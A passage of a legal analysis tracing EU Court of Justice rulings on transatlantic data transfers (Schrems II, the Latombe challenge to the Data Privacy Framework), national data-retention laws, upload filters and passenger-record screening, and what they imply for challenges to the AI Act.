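After the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, Facebook told the Irish regulator that it mostly relied on standard contractual clauses. Schrems rewrote his complaint to cover those clauses, and the regulator went to the Irish High Court because it doubted that the clauses themselves were valid. The High Court also asked the Court of Justice about Privacy Shield, the scheme that replaced Safe Harbour.

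In *Schrems II* (2020) the Court of Justice found two faults in Privacy Shield. The first was the breadth of American surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the programmes once a year, but not the individual targets. A presidential order, Executive Order 12333, allows agencies to collect data on its way to the United States, for example from undersea cables, with no court involved. A presidential directive of 2014 imposed some restraint but gave foreigners no rights they could enforce. The judges concluded that these rules did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary.

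This finding concerned necessity. The judges did not repeat the *Schrems I* language about the essence of private life, although both programmes give access to the content of communications.

The second fault concerned remedies. The United States had appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Secretary of State chose the ombudsperson, who had no specific protection from dismissal and could not issue decisions that bound the intelligence agencies. The judges found that such a body could not replace the tribunal that Article 47 requires.

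Several governments and Facebook had argued that foreign intelligence work lay outside EU law. The judges answered that a commercial company was making the transfer, so the GDPR applied whatever a foreign agency did with the data afterwards. (The Court has dealt with the member states' own agencies in a separate line of cases.)

The court upheld the clauses because they contain no finding about any country. A contract between two companies cannot bind the American government, but the Commission's template was still valid because it provides for stopping transfers. Before any transfer, the sender and the recipient must check whether the recipient can honour the contract under local law. If the recipient no longer can, it must tell the sender, which must then suspend the transfer. If the sender does not, the regulator must step in. This left thousands of companies, rather than the Commission,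 to decide whether the recipient country's law allowed adequate protection, though many had no means of judging US intelligence law.

### Latombe: the General Court accepts the third scheme

The United States responded with Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 and a regulation by the Attorney General, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. The order limited surveillance to listed purposes and required it to be proportionate. The regulation set up the Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through a national regulator. An official in the US intelligence community then investigates, and the review court can re-examine the result and issue decisions that bind the agencies. The complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place. On the basis of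 the order and the regulation, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023.

Philippe Latombe sued on 6 September 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *General Court of European Union dismissed challenge*, 2025). He is a French member of parliament and sits on the board of the French data protection regulator, but he acted in a personal capacity (Allioui, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). He argued as a user of online services that sent his data to the United States. The Commission objected that he had no standing. The General Court left that question open and dismissed the case on its merits, so the judgment does not make it easier for individuals to bring direct actions.

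His main argument was that the review court was not an independent tribunal established by law, because the executive had created it. The General Court looked at the safeguards around the judges rather than the kind of text that contained them. The judges serve fixed terms, the Attorney General can remove them only for specified reasons, and neither he nor the intelligence agencies may interfere in their work. The General Court also relied on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that monitors the system. Chambers' *EU General Court upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports that the court held that a body outside the ordinary judiciary can provide effective protection if its guarantees are essentially equivalent to those of Article 47.

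Latombe also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025) explains that the General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring only that a court can review the decision afterwards, which the review court does. The General Court also thought that the Court of Justice's stricter rulings on surveillance by member states concerned different situations. Its reading of *Schrems II* is open to doubt, because that judgment criticised collection without any judicial review, which does not settle whether later review is enough. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, held in *Big Brother Watch* (2021) that an independent body should authorise bulk interception at the outset.

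The General Court assessed the decision as of 10 July 2023, the day the Commission adopted it. President Trump dismissed three members of the oversight board in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum, but the court did not count this against the decision because it happened after that date. The court pointed instead to the Commission's duty to monitor American law and to suspend, amend or repeal the decision if protection weakens.

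Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb, called the case "a rather narrow challenge" in the group's published reaction, *EU-US Data Transfers*, and said a broader review of US law should end differently.

### The appeal, and the US Supreme Court

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. He argues that the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not secure their independence, and that the General Court should have considered the formal nature of the text that created the court. He repeats that bulk collection needs prior authorisation. He also objects that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Duball reported on the litigation.

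A US ruling has since raised an issue outside Latombe's grounds. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. Until then he had needed a reason, such as neglect of duty, and the Commission had cited that protection in its 2023 decision. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of Europe's national data protection regulators, asked the Commission to assess the consequences. In her letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), she called independent supervision "one of the key elements" of an adequacy finding. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Schrems's group, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for the decision to be withdrawn.

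US and EU officials disagreed with that. Alex Greenstein, who runs the scheme at the US Department of Commerce, said at a conference in November 2026 that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Both *Schrems* rulings were indeed decided on government access. But Article 8 of the Charter requires an independent authority to check compliance whoever handles the data, and the Court has enforced this strictly inside the EU. In 2014 it held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. Commissioners whom a president can dismiss for any reason seem unlikely to meet that standard, unless the essential equivalence test allows much more abroad than the Court allows at home.

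The threat to the review court is less clear. Christakis, Propp and Swire argued in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* (2026) that the Supreme Court had stopped only Congress from limiting the president's power of dismissal. The limits on removing the review court's judges come from the executive's own regulations, which older American rulings require it to obey while they remain in force. They compared this to a tax authority that promises by regulation not to penalise anyone who pays within 30 days, a promise that a taxpayer can enforce in court. They added that the Supreme Court expressly left open the position of adjudicators such as tax judges and did not disturb earlier rulings protecting lower-ranking officers from dismissal.

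This is persuasive as an account of what *Slaughter* decided, though all three had proposed this kind of design in 2022 and so were defending their own idea. Their argument doesn't settle whether the protection will last. noyb objects that the president can change the executive order whenever he likes, and Christakis and colleagues accept that the protection lasts only as long as the order and the regulation do. To rule on Latombe's first two grounds, the Court of Justice will have to decide whether independence that the government can lawfully withdraw counts as independence.

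He will have difficulty using the events of 2025 and 2026, since an appeal concerns errors of law in a judgment about the situation in July 2023. A reference from a national court is a better way to raise those events, because *Schrems I* requires judges hearing a reference to consider later circumstances. Schrems told reporters in August 2026 that his lawyers were drafting a new complaint based partly on *Slaughter*, but he had not filed it by 19 November. The Commission is due to evaluate the framework again in 2027, according to Euronews (2025).

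If the judges struck down the framework, the effect on companies would depend on their reasons. A ruling about the FTC alone would hurt companies that rely only on the framework, while others could keep using standard contractual clauses, which never depended on the FTC. If the judges rejected the surveillance safeguards, the clauses would be at risk too, because senders rely on the same safeguards when they assess American law.

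### What carries over to AI

The requirement that protection be effective in practice applies less directly to the AI Act than to adequacy decisions. EU judges look at how American law works because an adequacy decision is a claim about how it works. They normally assess ordinary EU legislation on the facts and law at the time of its adoption, and do not strike it down for working badly later. If judges in some member state approved every police request for live face recognition without reading it, that would be a strong ground for challenging the national practice but a weak one for challenging Article 5 of the Act.

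The time limits are more encouraging for a challenger. Safe Harbour had been in force for 15 years when the Court of Justice struck it down, in a case that began with one complaint to a regulator. The court could strike down an unlawful provision of the AI Act just as late.

The ruling on the ombudsperson is relevant to complaints under the AI Act. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to the authorities that supervise AI systems, but it does not promise the complainant a decision. On its own, that looks like a weak remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. The Act's defenders would reply that a European wrongly flagged by an AI system can also use data protection law and sue in a national court, neither of which was realistically open to Europeans under Privacy Shield.

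AI developers also depend on the transfer decisions whenever someone in the EU sends them personal data. A European subsidiary may pass users' conversations to its American parent for training, or a hospital may send records to an American company to adapt a medical model. Remote access from abroad also counts as a transfer. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China, which included access to European users' data by staff there. The same year, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China, which has no adequacy decision.

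Much training data reaches American companies without a European company sending it. The Court held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that a person who puts personal data on a web page hosted in the EU does not thereby transfer it to every country where people can read it. An American company that copies European web pages itself, or directly collects what users type into its chatbot, may have no European sender whose transfer a regulator could stop. The GDPR can still apply to that company, but the end of an adequacy decision would change little for it.

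Striking down a decision that allowed data transfers could also affect data already stored abroad. When the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers to the United States, it also ordered the company to stop unlawfully storing the transferred data there. A company can delete or return stored records, but neither *Schrems* ruling dealt with what happens to a model already trained on them.

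## 2016 to 2024: surveillance by states and the meaning of national security

While the Court of Justice was reviewing American surveillance under the Charter, several EU governments were requiring phone and internet companies to keep records on all their customers. The Data Retention Directive had required this until the Court struck it down in 2014, but that ruling did not repeal the national laws implementing it. From 2016, companies, campaigners and a convicted murderer challenged those laws, and the governments usually replied that national security was their responsibility rather than the EU's.

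These cases concerned national laws, which the Court cannot strike down. It rules on what EU law allows, and national judges must then set aside any national law that conflicts with it. None of the cases therefore removed an EU act, but they matter for the AI Act because they settled when a government that invokes national security must still respect the Charter.

### Tele2 Sverige and Watson: no blanket storage to fight crime

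On 9 April 2014, the day after the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid, the operator Tele2 told Sweden's telecoms regulator that it would stop storing its customers' records. The regulator ordered it to start again, and Tele2 went to court. In Britain, the Labour MP Tom Watson and others challenged a 2014 act that let ministers order companies to keep records for up to a year. The Court decided the two cases together in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016).

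With the directive gone, it was not obvious that the Charter applied to either law, because under Article 51 it binds governments only when they implement EU law. The judges relied on another directive, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which requires phone and internet companies to keep communications confidential and to erase or anonymise records they no longer need. Article 15(1) of that directive lets governments make exceptions for certain aims, including national security and fighting crime. A government that orders companies to store records is using that exception, and Article 15(1) would have no purpose if such orders fell outside the directive. The government is therefore implementing EU law, so the Charter applies.

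The judges then held that a government may not make companies keep the traffic data (who contacted whom, when and for how long) and location data of all their users to fight crime, even terrorism and organised crime. Governments may order targeted storage to fight serious crime if the law limits the kinds of data, the means of communication, the people concerned and the period.

Governments objected that nobody knows in advance whose records the police will need, such as those of a future murder victim. Estonia called the targeting criteria impractical, and Slovakia complained that the case law put privacy above the rights of crime victims, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal (2025) in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Some people in France said the judges did not understand police work, but a French Senate committee doubted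 this in 2023 because about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the Court in the main cases.

It is unclear how much blanket storage helps to fight crime. Police forces questioned for a 2020 Commission study could not give reliable figures on how many cases had depended on such records. An academic study of 11 member states, published in 2026, found that crime fell after governments introduced storage duties, though only after a year or more. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), who describe both studies in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, add that the effect seems to come from deterrence rather than arrests. Governments will find this effect awkward to rely on, because people are deterred when they feel watched, and in 2014 the judges counted the feeling of constant surveillance among the harms of the Data Retention Directive.

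Campaigners prefer a "quick freeze", in which the police order a company to preserve what it already holds. Governments answer that the police can only freeze what companies happen to have kept. But figures that member states gave the Commission for a 2011 evaluation weaken the case for storing records for a year or longer, because about 90% of the records the police requested were no more than six months old when first requested.

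### Who handles the data

*Tele2* was about crime. Governments thought they had a better argument about intelligence agencies, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Court ruled on this argument in two cases on 6 October 2020.

In *Privacy International*, a London campaign group challenged the British practice of ordering phone companies to pass records in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, French and Belgian groups challenged laws that required companies to store everyone's records. The French law also allowed the authorities to make operators run software on their networks to look for patterns that might point to terrorism.

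Governments relied on Article 4(2) and on the ePrivacy Directive, which does not cover state activities in the field of security. They also had a precedent from 2006, when the Court held that airlines' transfers of passenger data to the American authorities fell outside the data protection directive then in force because the transfers served public security. Fortune (2020) reported that the Commission took the governments' side on the scope of EU law.

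The judges agreed that each state defines its essential security interests and decides how to protect them. But they held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. The ePrivacy Directive applies when a government orders a phone company to store records or hand them over, because the company does the processing and the directive regulates phone companies. If the state intercepts communications itself, without placing any duty on a company, the directive does not apply, and the people affected have to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

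So the Charter probably does not apply when an intelligence agency picks up phone signals with its own antenna, but it does apply when the agency orders the operator to copy the same calls.

The judges held that the 2006 ruling did not apply because it rested on the wording of an older directive, which excluded security processing no matter who carried it out. Lawmakers can evidently choose how far such an exclusion reaches, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act again excludes national security uses whoever carries them out.

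Some scholars who welcomed the result disliked the reasoning. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024) argued in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* that the test ignores how agencies now work. Pegasus, a spyware program, gives an agency everything on a phone without the operator's help, so it seems to escape EU law even though it is far more intrusive than a list of calls. They would instead ask whether a measure affects people whose data EU law protects. But most security measures affect somebody's data, so their test would leave Article 4(2) with little effect.

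Governments have tried to get round the ruling through legislation. If EU data laws excluded all storage for national security, including storage by companies, a government ordering it might no longer be implementing EU law, in which case the Charter would not apply. Member states pressed for something like this in negotiations on an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive. It became a major sticking point, and the Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. Even with such an exclusion, the Charter might still apply in part. Several German scholars argue that mass surveillance restricts the free movement of services between member states, which would bring it within the Charter's scope. Others disagree, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. The European Court of Human Rights could review such storage even if EU law excluded it.

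### What counts as national security

In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court also defined national security as protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". That covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those, such as terrorism, that directly threaten society, the population or the state.

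A government also has to show a threat to national security that is genuine and present, or at least foreseeable. The Court distinguished such a threat from the general risk to public security that always exists, so a government cannot treat the permanent risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones, as a national security threat.

In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the Court held that even particularly serious crime does not count as a threat to national security. An Irish court had sentenced Graham Dwyer to life imprisonment for murder in 2015, partly on the basis of phone records, and he challenged the law under which operators had stored them. The Commission suggested that particularly serious crime could be treated as a national security threat, but the Court disagreed because a murder, unlike a terrorist campaign, does not threaten the functioning of the state. Denmark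 argued that the police should at least be able to use records that companies were already storing for national security. The Court rejected that too, because the ban on blanket storage for fighting crime would otherwise have little effect.

The boundary between national security and public security is less clear than the Court suggested. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point out that earlier rulings defined threats to public security in much the same terms, including threats to the working of institutions, the survival of the population and military interests. Terrorism falls into both categories. They conclude that the difference may be one of timing, with national security requiring a threat that is present or foreseeable.

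France shows how far a government can stretch the national security exception. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal's 2026 briefing, the French public prosecutor has affirmed a continuing threat since 1994, and the state keeps ordering companies to store everyone's data on that basis. France's highest administrative and criminal courts have accepted this. The Court of Justice said in 2020 that such storage must not be systematic, but it left national judges or independent bodies to check whether the threat exists. If they accept the government's word every year, an exception meant for emergencies becomes routine.

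### The scale

The legal scholar Robinson (2023) described the result as a "hierarchy of public interest objectives", in which a more serious intrusion needs a more important aim. Protecting national security ranks highest, followed by fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security, and then fighting crime in general. The table combines the 2020 ruling with later ones, largely following Mildebrath and González Vidal's 2025 survey.

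| What a government requires or does | Aim that can justify it | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies store everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security, genuine and present or foreseeable | What is strictly necessary, renewable if the threat persists | A court or independent body must be able to check the order and make a binding decision |
| Companies store traffic and location data for selected people, places or periods | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | What is strictly necessary, renewable | No specific rule for storage |
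| Companies freeze data they already hold | Serious crime, national security | A specified period | Effective review by a court |
| Companies store the IP address behind every internet connection | The same aims as for targeted storage; since 2024, any crime if companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data | What is strictly necessary | No specific rule for storage |
| Companies store subscribers' names and contact details | Any crime | None required | No specific rule for storage |
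| Companies run everyone's traffic and location data through software | A national security threat, as in the first row | What is strictly necessary | Binding review by a court or independent body |
| Companies pass on a person's traffic and location data in real time | Reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism | What is strictly necessary | Prior approval, or approval soon afterwards if urgent |
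| Officials look at stored traffic and location data | The aim for which companies stored it, or a weightier one | Only the period the investigation needs | Prior approval, or approval soon afterwards if urgent |

The row on software is probably the most useful for AI. The Court treated the French pattern-searching as an intrusion into the privacy of everyone whose data went through the software, not only of the people it flagged. That supports the objection that live face recognition affects every passer-by. The Court attached conditions much like those it had set for Canada's passenger screening, and also required the authority to publish general information about the analysis.

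The European Law Blog (2020) called the two 2020 rulings "a victory and a defeat for privacy". The Court rejected governments' argument that EU law did not apply to them, but allowed them to store everybody's data in a national security emergency. Robinson thought the Court had conceded this "through gritted teeth".

### Prokuratuur: who may approve access

An Estonian court sentenced a woman to two years in prison for a series of thefts, using someone else's bank card, and violence against people involved in court proceedings. Some of the stolen goods were worth as little as €3. The evidence included reports based on her phone records, which the public prosecutor's office had authorised the police to obtain. Estonia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the prosecutor's authorisation was sufficient.

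In *Prokuratuur*, decided on 2 March 2021, the judges held that only serious crime can justify access to traffic or location data that can reveal a person's private life, however short the period the data cover.

The judges then held that a prosecutor could not give permission. Estonian law required prosecutors to act independently and to gather evidence both for and against the suspect, but they did not think that was enough. The reviewer has to be a third party, and someone who directs the investigation and later argues the case in court has an interest in the outcome. In Dwyer's case the Court applied the same reasoning to a police officer, even one helped by a unit with some autonomy within the force.

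The European Court of Human Rights has been less demanding. In *Ben Faiza v. France*, it accepted a prosecutor's authorisation to obtain this sort of data because a court could review it later.

If a country's rules under the AI Act let prosecutors in charge of investigations authorise live face recognition, those rules would be open to the same objection as in *Prokuratuur*, that such prosecutors are not independent.

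### SpaceNet: shorter storage does not help

Germany had tried to limit its data retention law. Companies had to store traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, compared with up to two years under the old directive. The law excluded the content of messages, e-mail and the websites people visited, and it restricted who could obtain the records. According to eucrim, the law had been on hold since 2017. The German Federal Administrative Court thought it might be limited enough to comply with EU law.

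The Court of Justice disagreed in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a good deal about someone's private life. The law firm Wiggin explained that strict rules on access could not save the law either, because the Court treated storage and access as separate intrusions, as it had in 2014.

In *SpaceNet*, the judges confirmed that governments may require companies to store every user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to help fight serious crime. This gave governments some comfort, but the judges had already allowed it in 2020, so the ruling did not loosen the rules.

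### Hadopi: the rules loosen

The loosening came over illegal downloads. Hadopi was the French authority responsible for online copyright, and its system worked in stages:

1. Organisations representing rights holders collect the IP addresses of people sharing copyrighted files.
2. The authority asks internet providers for the names and contact details behind those addresses.
3. It sends the subscriber a warning, and a second one if the sharing goes on.
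4. After a third time it can refer the case to the prosecutor, typically for the minor offence of failing to prevent misuse of one's internet connection.

Four groups, including the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, asked France's Council of State to annul the decree behind the system. They had a strong case on the 2020 scale, which let states make providers store everyone's IP addresses only to fight serious crime. Having a poorly secured wifi router is not a serious crime.

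In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), usually called *Hadopi*, a rare sitting of the full Court upheld France's system for identifying online copyright infringers, subject to conditions. The Court held that storing IP addresses is not always a serious intrusion, but becomes one if someone can combine the addresses with other data to build a profile of a person. A state can rule that out by requiring providers to keep a "genuinely watertight separation" between names, IP addresses, traffic data and location data. Storing IP addresses to fight any crime, not only copyright infringement, can then be lawful.

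Officials may use the data only to identify a suspect. They may not track a person's browsing, and they may disclose which files someone shared only to the prosecutor. In most cases they do not need a court's approval first. But a third offence lets the authority connect a name with several film or book titles, which may reveal something about the person's politics, religion or sex life. A court or independent body must then approve the connection, and software alone cannot do this. An independent body must also check the system regularly for security and reliability.

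The judges' main practical reason was that an IP address is often the only way to identify who committed an offence online, and they saw a risk of "systemic impunity" without it. Governments had been saying this for years. Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, supports the ruling and doubts that a quick freeze is a workable alternative, since the data may already be gone.

The ruling lets the state identify the person behind an IP address it already has, but forbids officials to examine what else that person does online. *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), by the association that lost the case, calls the ruling a "major U-turn" and goes too far in claiming that the Court opened the way to mass surveillance of the internet. Critics have a stronger argument when they doubt that identity can be kept separate from online activity. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that Marcin Rojszczak,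 a legal scholar, thinks the Court paid too little attention to how easily authorities can combine data and draw inferences. Maurer and Tuchtfeld object that the Court did not properly consider less intrusive alternatives.

The judges' method also changed. In *SpaceNet* they asked what the stored data could reveal, and good security around it did not help the government. In *Hadopi* the seriousness of the intrusion depends on how providers store the data. Future defenders of an intrusive AI system will want to use that argument, for instance by saying that the intrusion is slight because the camera deletes non-matching faces within a second.

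### 2025 and 2026: how far Hadopi reaches

Europe's data protection regulators said in November 2024 that *Hadopi* could not justify blanket storage of more revealing data, such as location records. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, proposed allowing almost exactly that in an opinion of 3 September 2026. He argued that states could order blanket storage of *all* traffic and location data, under strict conditions, if companies kept the categories completely separate for the whole storage period, according to the Court's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). His opinion concerns *Académie Fiscale*, a pending case on Belgium's 2022 storage law, which replaced one that the Belgian Constitutional Court had partly annulled after *La Quadrature du Net*.

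The Belgian law would still fail because it does not require proper separation and sometimes lets companies decide which data to keep and for how long. But if the judges accept his general argument, the ban in *Tele2* will become little more than a requirement to design databases well.

The argument is weaker for location data than for IP addresses. An IP address reveals little until someone links it to a name or a list of websites. A year of one phone's movements shows where its owner sleeps and works, which is often enough to identify them without any other database. The judges began deliberating in September 2026.

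National courts have continued to apply the stricter rulings. The Czech Supreme Court upheld an April 2025 judgment in favour of the journalist Jan Cibulka and found that the country's data storage law breached EU law. The ministry of industry and trade had to apologise to him, as European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, reported in *Czech ministry apologizes to journalist for blanket collection of mobile phone data*.

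Germany's government has proposed storing IP addresses for three months. The European Commission had planned to propose an EU-wide storage law by the middle of 2026, but in July Mildebrath and González Vidal thought its prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Because such a law would be an EU act, the Court could declare it invalid, as it did the directive in 2014.

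## 2022 to 2024: laws the Court saved by reading them narrowly, and one it did not

The judges declare an EU law invalid only as a last resort. If the wording allows more than one meaning, they must choose one that complies with the Charter, even if it is not the most natural. Four rulings between 2022 and 2024 show how far this rule can go in saving a law. They concerned upload filters, the screening of air passengers, fingerprints in identity cards, and public registers of company owners. The rulings suggest that a successful Charter challenge to the AI Act may well leave the Act in force, but with a narrower reading.

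### The rule

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) restated in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about air passengers, that judges must interpret an EU act, as far as possible, in a way that keeps it valid. When a directive leaves governments choices, they likewise may not rely on a reading of it that would breach fundamental rights.

This is in tension with the first condition of the proportionality test, that the law itself must define how far it limits a right, because people cannot find limits in a law before judges have added them. The Court's answer is that lawmakers may use open terms so that a law can adapt to new circumstances, and that judges may then specify its scope. This suits lawmakers better than the people affected. Member states had to apply the passenger directive from May 2018, but the Court did not announce the directive's limits until June 2022.

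### Upload filters: a government loses

Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes platforms on which users share videos, music and other works directly liable for illegal uploads. A platform can avoid liability if, among other things, it makes its best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland brought a direct action on 24 May 2019, arguing that this requirement amounted to automated censorship and breached the freedom of expression in Article 11 of the Charter.

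According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Poland mainly asked the Court to annul only the filtering duties in Article 17 and, failing that, the whole article. In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the Court refused the first request because the filtering duties were part of a single liability scheme, and removing them would have made it a different scheme. It therefore reviewed the whole article.

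A request to strike out the AI Act's exceptions for live face recognition would meet the same obstacle. A ban without exceptions would at least be coherent, as the unisex insurance rule was after the Court removed the opt-out in *Test-Achats*. Governments would object that they agreed to the ban only because of the exceptions, but this should carry little weight. The Court held in 2005 that whether part of an act can be removed is an objective question, regardless of lawmakers' political intentions.

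The judges agreed with Poland that the directive limits free expression, since big platforms cannot check uploads in advance without automatic tools. They upheld Article 17 because of the safeguards it contains, which the Court's press release on the judgment (2022) lists:

- Platforms' measures may not block lawful uploads.
- National law must allow users to upload parody and pastiche, for example, and platforms must tell users about these exceptions.
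- A platform is liable only if rights holders have given it the information it needs to recognise their works.
- There is no general duty to monitor, so a platform need not block something if it would have to make its own legal assessment to know that it was unlawful.
- Users can complain if a platform blocks lawful content by mistake.

The first safeguard is the most demanding. The Court said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would breach the Charter. It did not examine whether any existing filter can do this, and recognising parody is hard for software. The Court upheld the law on the assumption that platforms and governments would apply it properly, and left national courts to deal with any failures.

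### Air passengers: a directive with most of its powers cut back

The Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the records with databases and with criteria for spotting suspicious travellers. Staff check each match and pass those they don't rule out to the police or other authorities. Belgium's law went further than the directive required, as it also covered trains, buses and ships and allowed the authorities to use the data for immigration control.

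The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged that law in Belgium's Constitutional Court on 24 July 2017. Catherine Forget, who acted for the association, explains in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* (2025) that in Belgium an association can challenge a new law directly within six months, without finding a person whom the law has harmed. Forget describes lawyers working largely unpaid in their spare time against a state backed by large firms. In October 2019 the Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. The association thus got an EU law reviewed in Luxembourg, where it could not have brought a direct action. A Belgian law authorising live face recognition could be challenged in the same way.

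The association had hoped that the 2014 ruling on phone records would lead the Court to strike down the directive. Two days after the association sued, the Court issued Opinion 1/15 on the agreement with Canada. The opinion accepted the transfer of every passenger's data, subject to strict conditions. Forget writes that from then on the association expected the Court to impose conditions on the directive rather than strike it down.

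It was right. On 21 June 2022 the judges described the directive as setting up a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime covering everyone who travels by air. They still held it valid, provided that authorities read it as follows.

| Subject | What the directive's text appeared to allow | What the Court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Open categories, such as "general remarks" and "all forms of payment information" | Only the listed details about children travelling alone, and only payment for the ticket |
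| Crimes | Terrorism, and 26 types of offence if the maximum sentence is at least three years | Terrorism and serious crime with an objective link, at least an indirect one, to air travel |
| Other uses | No clear bar on use by intelligence services, as Belgium read it | None beyond fighting terrorism and serious crime, and no shared database with other purposes |
| Flights within the EU | All or some, as each government chose | All flights only during a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited time and subject to review; otherwise selected routes, travel patterns or airports |
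| Databases | Any "relevant" ones | Only those on people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert |
| Later access to records | Approval by a court or other national authority, required only after six months | Approval by a court or independent body from the start, except in urgent cases |
| Storage | Five years for everyone | Six months for everyone, and up to five years only where there is objective evidence of a risk |

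Some of these readings were modest, such as the judges' choice of the narrowest meaning for the vague phrase "relevant databases". The ruling on storage is much harder to describe as interpretation. Article 12 required governments to keep the records for five years, yet the Court held that a national law doing so for all passengers breaches Article 12. It relied on the preamble, under which records should be kept only as long as necessary.

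Commentators noticed how far the judges had gone in reinterpreting the directive. One analysis is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, while the European Law Blog used a more favourable title, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), the campaign group EDRi still regretted that the directive had survived. Its headline is accurate, because the authorities may still screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU.

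The judges had made no such effort to rescue the Data Retention Directive in 2014, probably because its text gave them less to work with. The PNR Directive bans the use of sensitive data, requires human checks and supervision, and includes a commitment in its preamble to respect privacy and take account of the Court's recent case law. Its drafters had evidently learned from the 2014 ruling. The AI Act refers to fundamental rights even more often, so judges have plenty of material for saving it with a narrow reading.

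A narrow reading leaves the published text of the directive unchanged, so an official who consults only the text will think that the old powers still exist. Governments may also interpret the Court's conditions generously, as Forget says the Belgian government did in a draft law meant to carry out the ruling.

### Five wrong matches out of six

According to figures the Commission collected, staff who checked the screening software's matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people it had identified were false positives.

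The judges found that this figure made the intrusion more serious, because it meant staff had looked closely at the records of many innocent people. It also cast some doubt on whether the system was suitable for fighting crime, but they held that it was, since the software had found passengers who did present a risk. They added that its suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly. Governments also have to review the screening criteria regularly and reduce the number of false matches.

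The Court therefore set no maximum error rate, and it tolerated a system whose flags were wrong far more often than they were right. The judges mentioned that the software might also miss dangerous passengers, but did not say how many.

The Court was stricter about the human check than in Opinion 1/15, which left open how thorough it had to be. National law must give staff clear and precise rules. The unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound and whether the screening discriminates, and must keep records of the checks. Staff may not pass on a match if the check finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer. An officer who confirms a match within seconds, with no criteria to apply, would not meet these requirements.

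The ruling also gives people who challenge a decision a right to some explanation. The authorities need not disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure, but the person must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the person does, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. The person must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

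### The passage on self-learning AI

The directive lets the units compare records with "pre-determined criteria". The Court held that this wording rules out "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems" that can change the assessment process, especially the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The wording alone would have been enough, but the Court gave two further reasons. The opacity of AI might make it impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone, which could make human checks and supervision pointless. That opacity might also deprive the person of the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, since nobody can show that a result is discriminatory without knowing how the program reached it.

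This is the Court's most direct statement on AI in policing. Its earlier rulings on automated analysis required models to be reliable and non-discriminatory but did not exclude any particular technology. In this case, the judges barred a specific technology and linked the problem to Article 47, which applies to far more than airline records.

It is less clear how much the passage forbids. Read narrowly, it covers only systems that change their own criteria while in use. Most face recognition software would be allowed on this reading, because it learns from training images before the police receive it and then stays fixed until the developer releases an update that people can test first. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* suggests a somewhat wider reading, in which the judges meant to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in *developing* the criteria.

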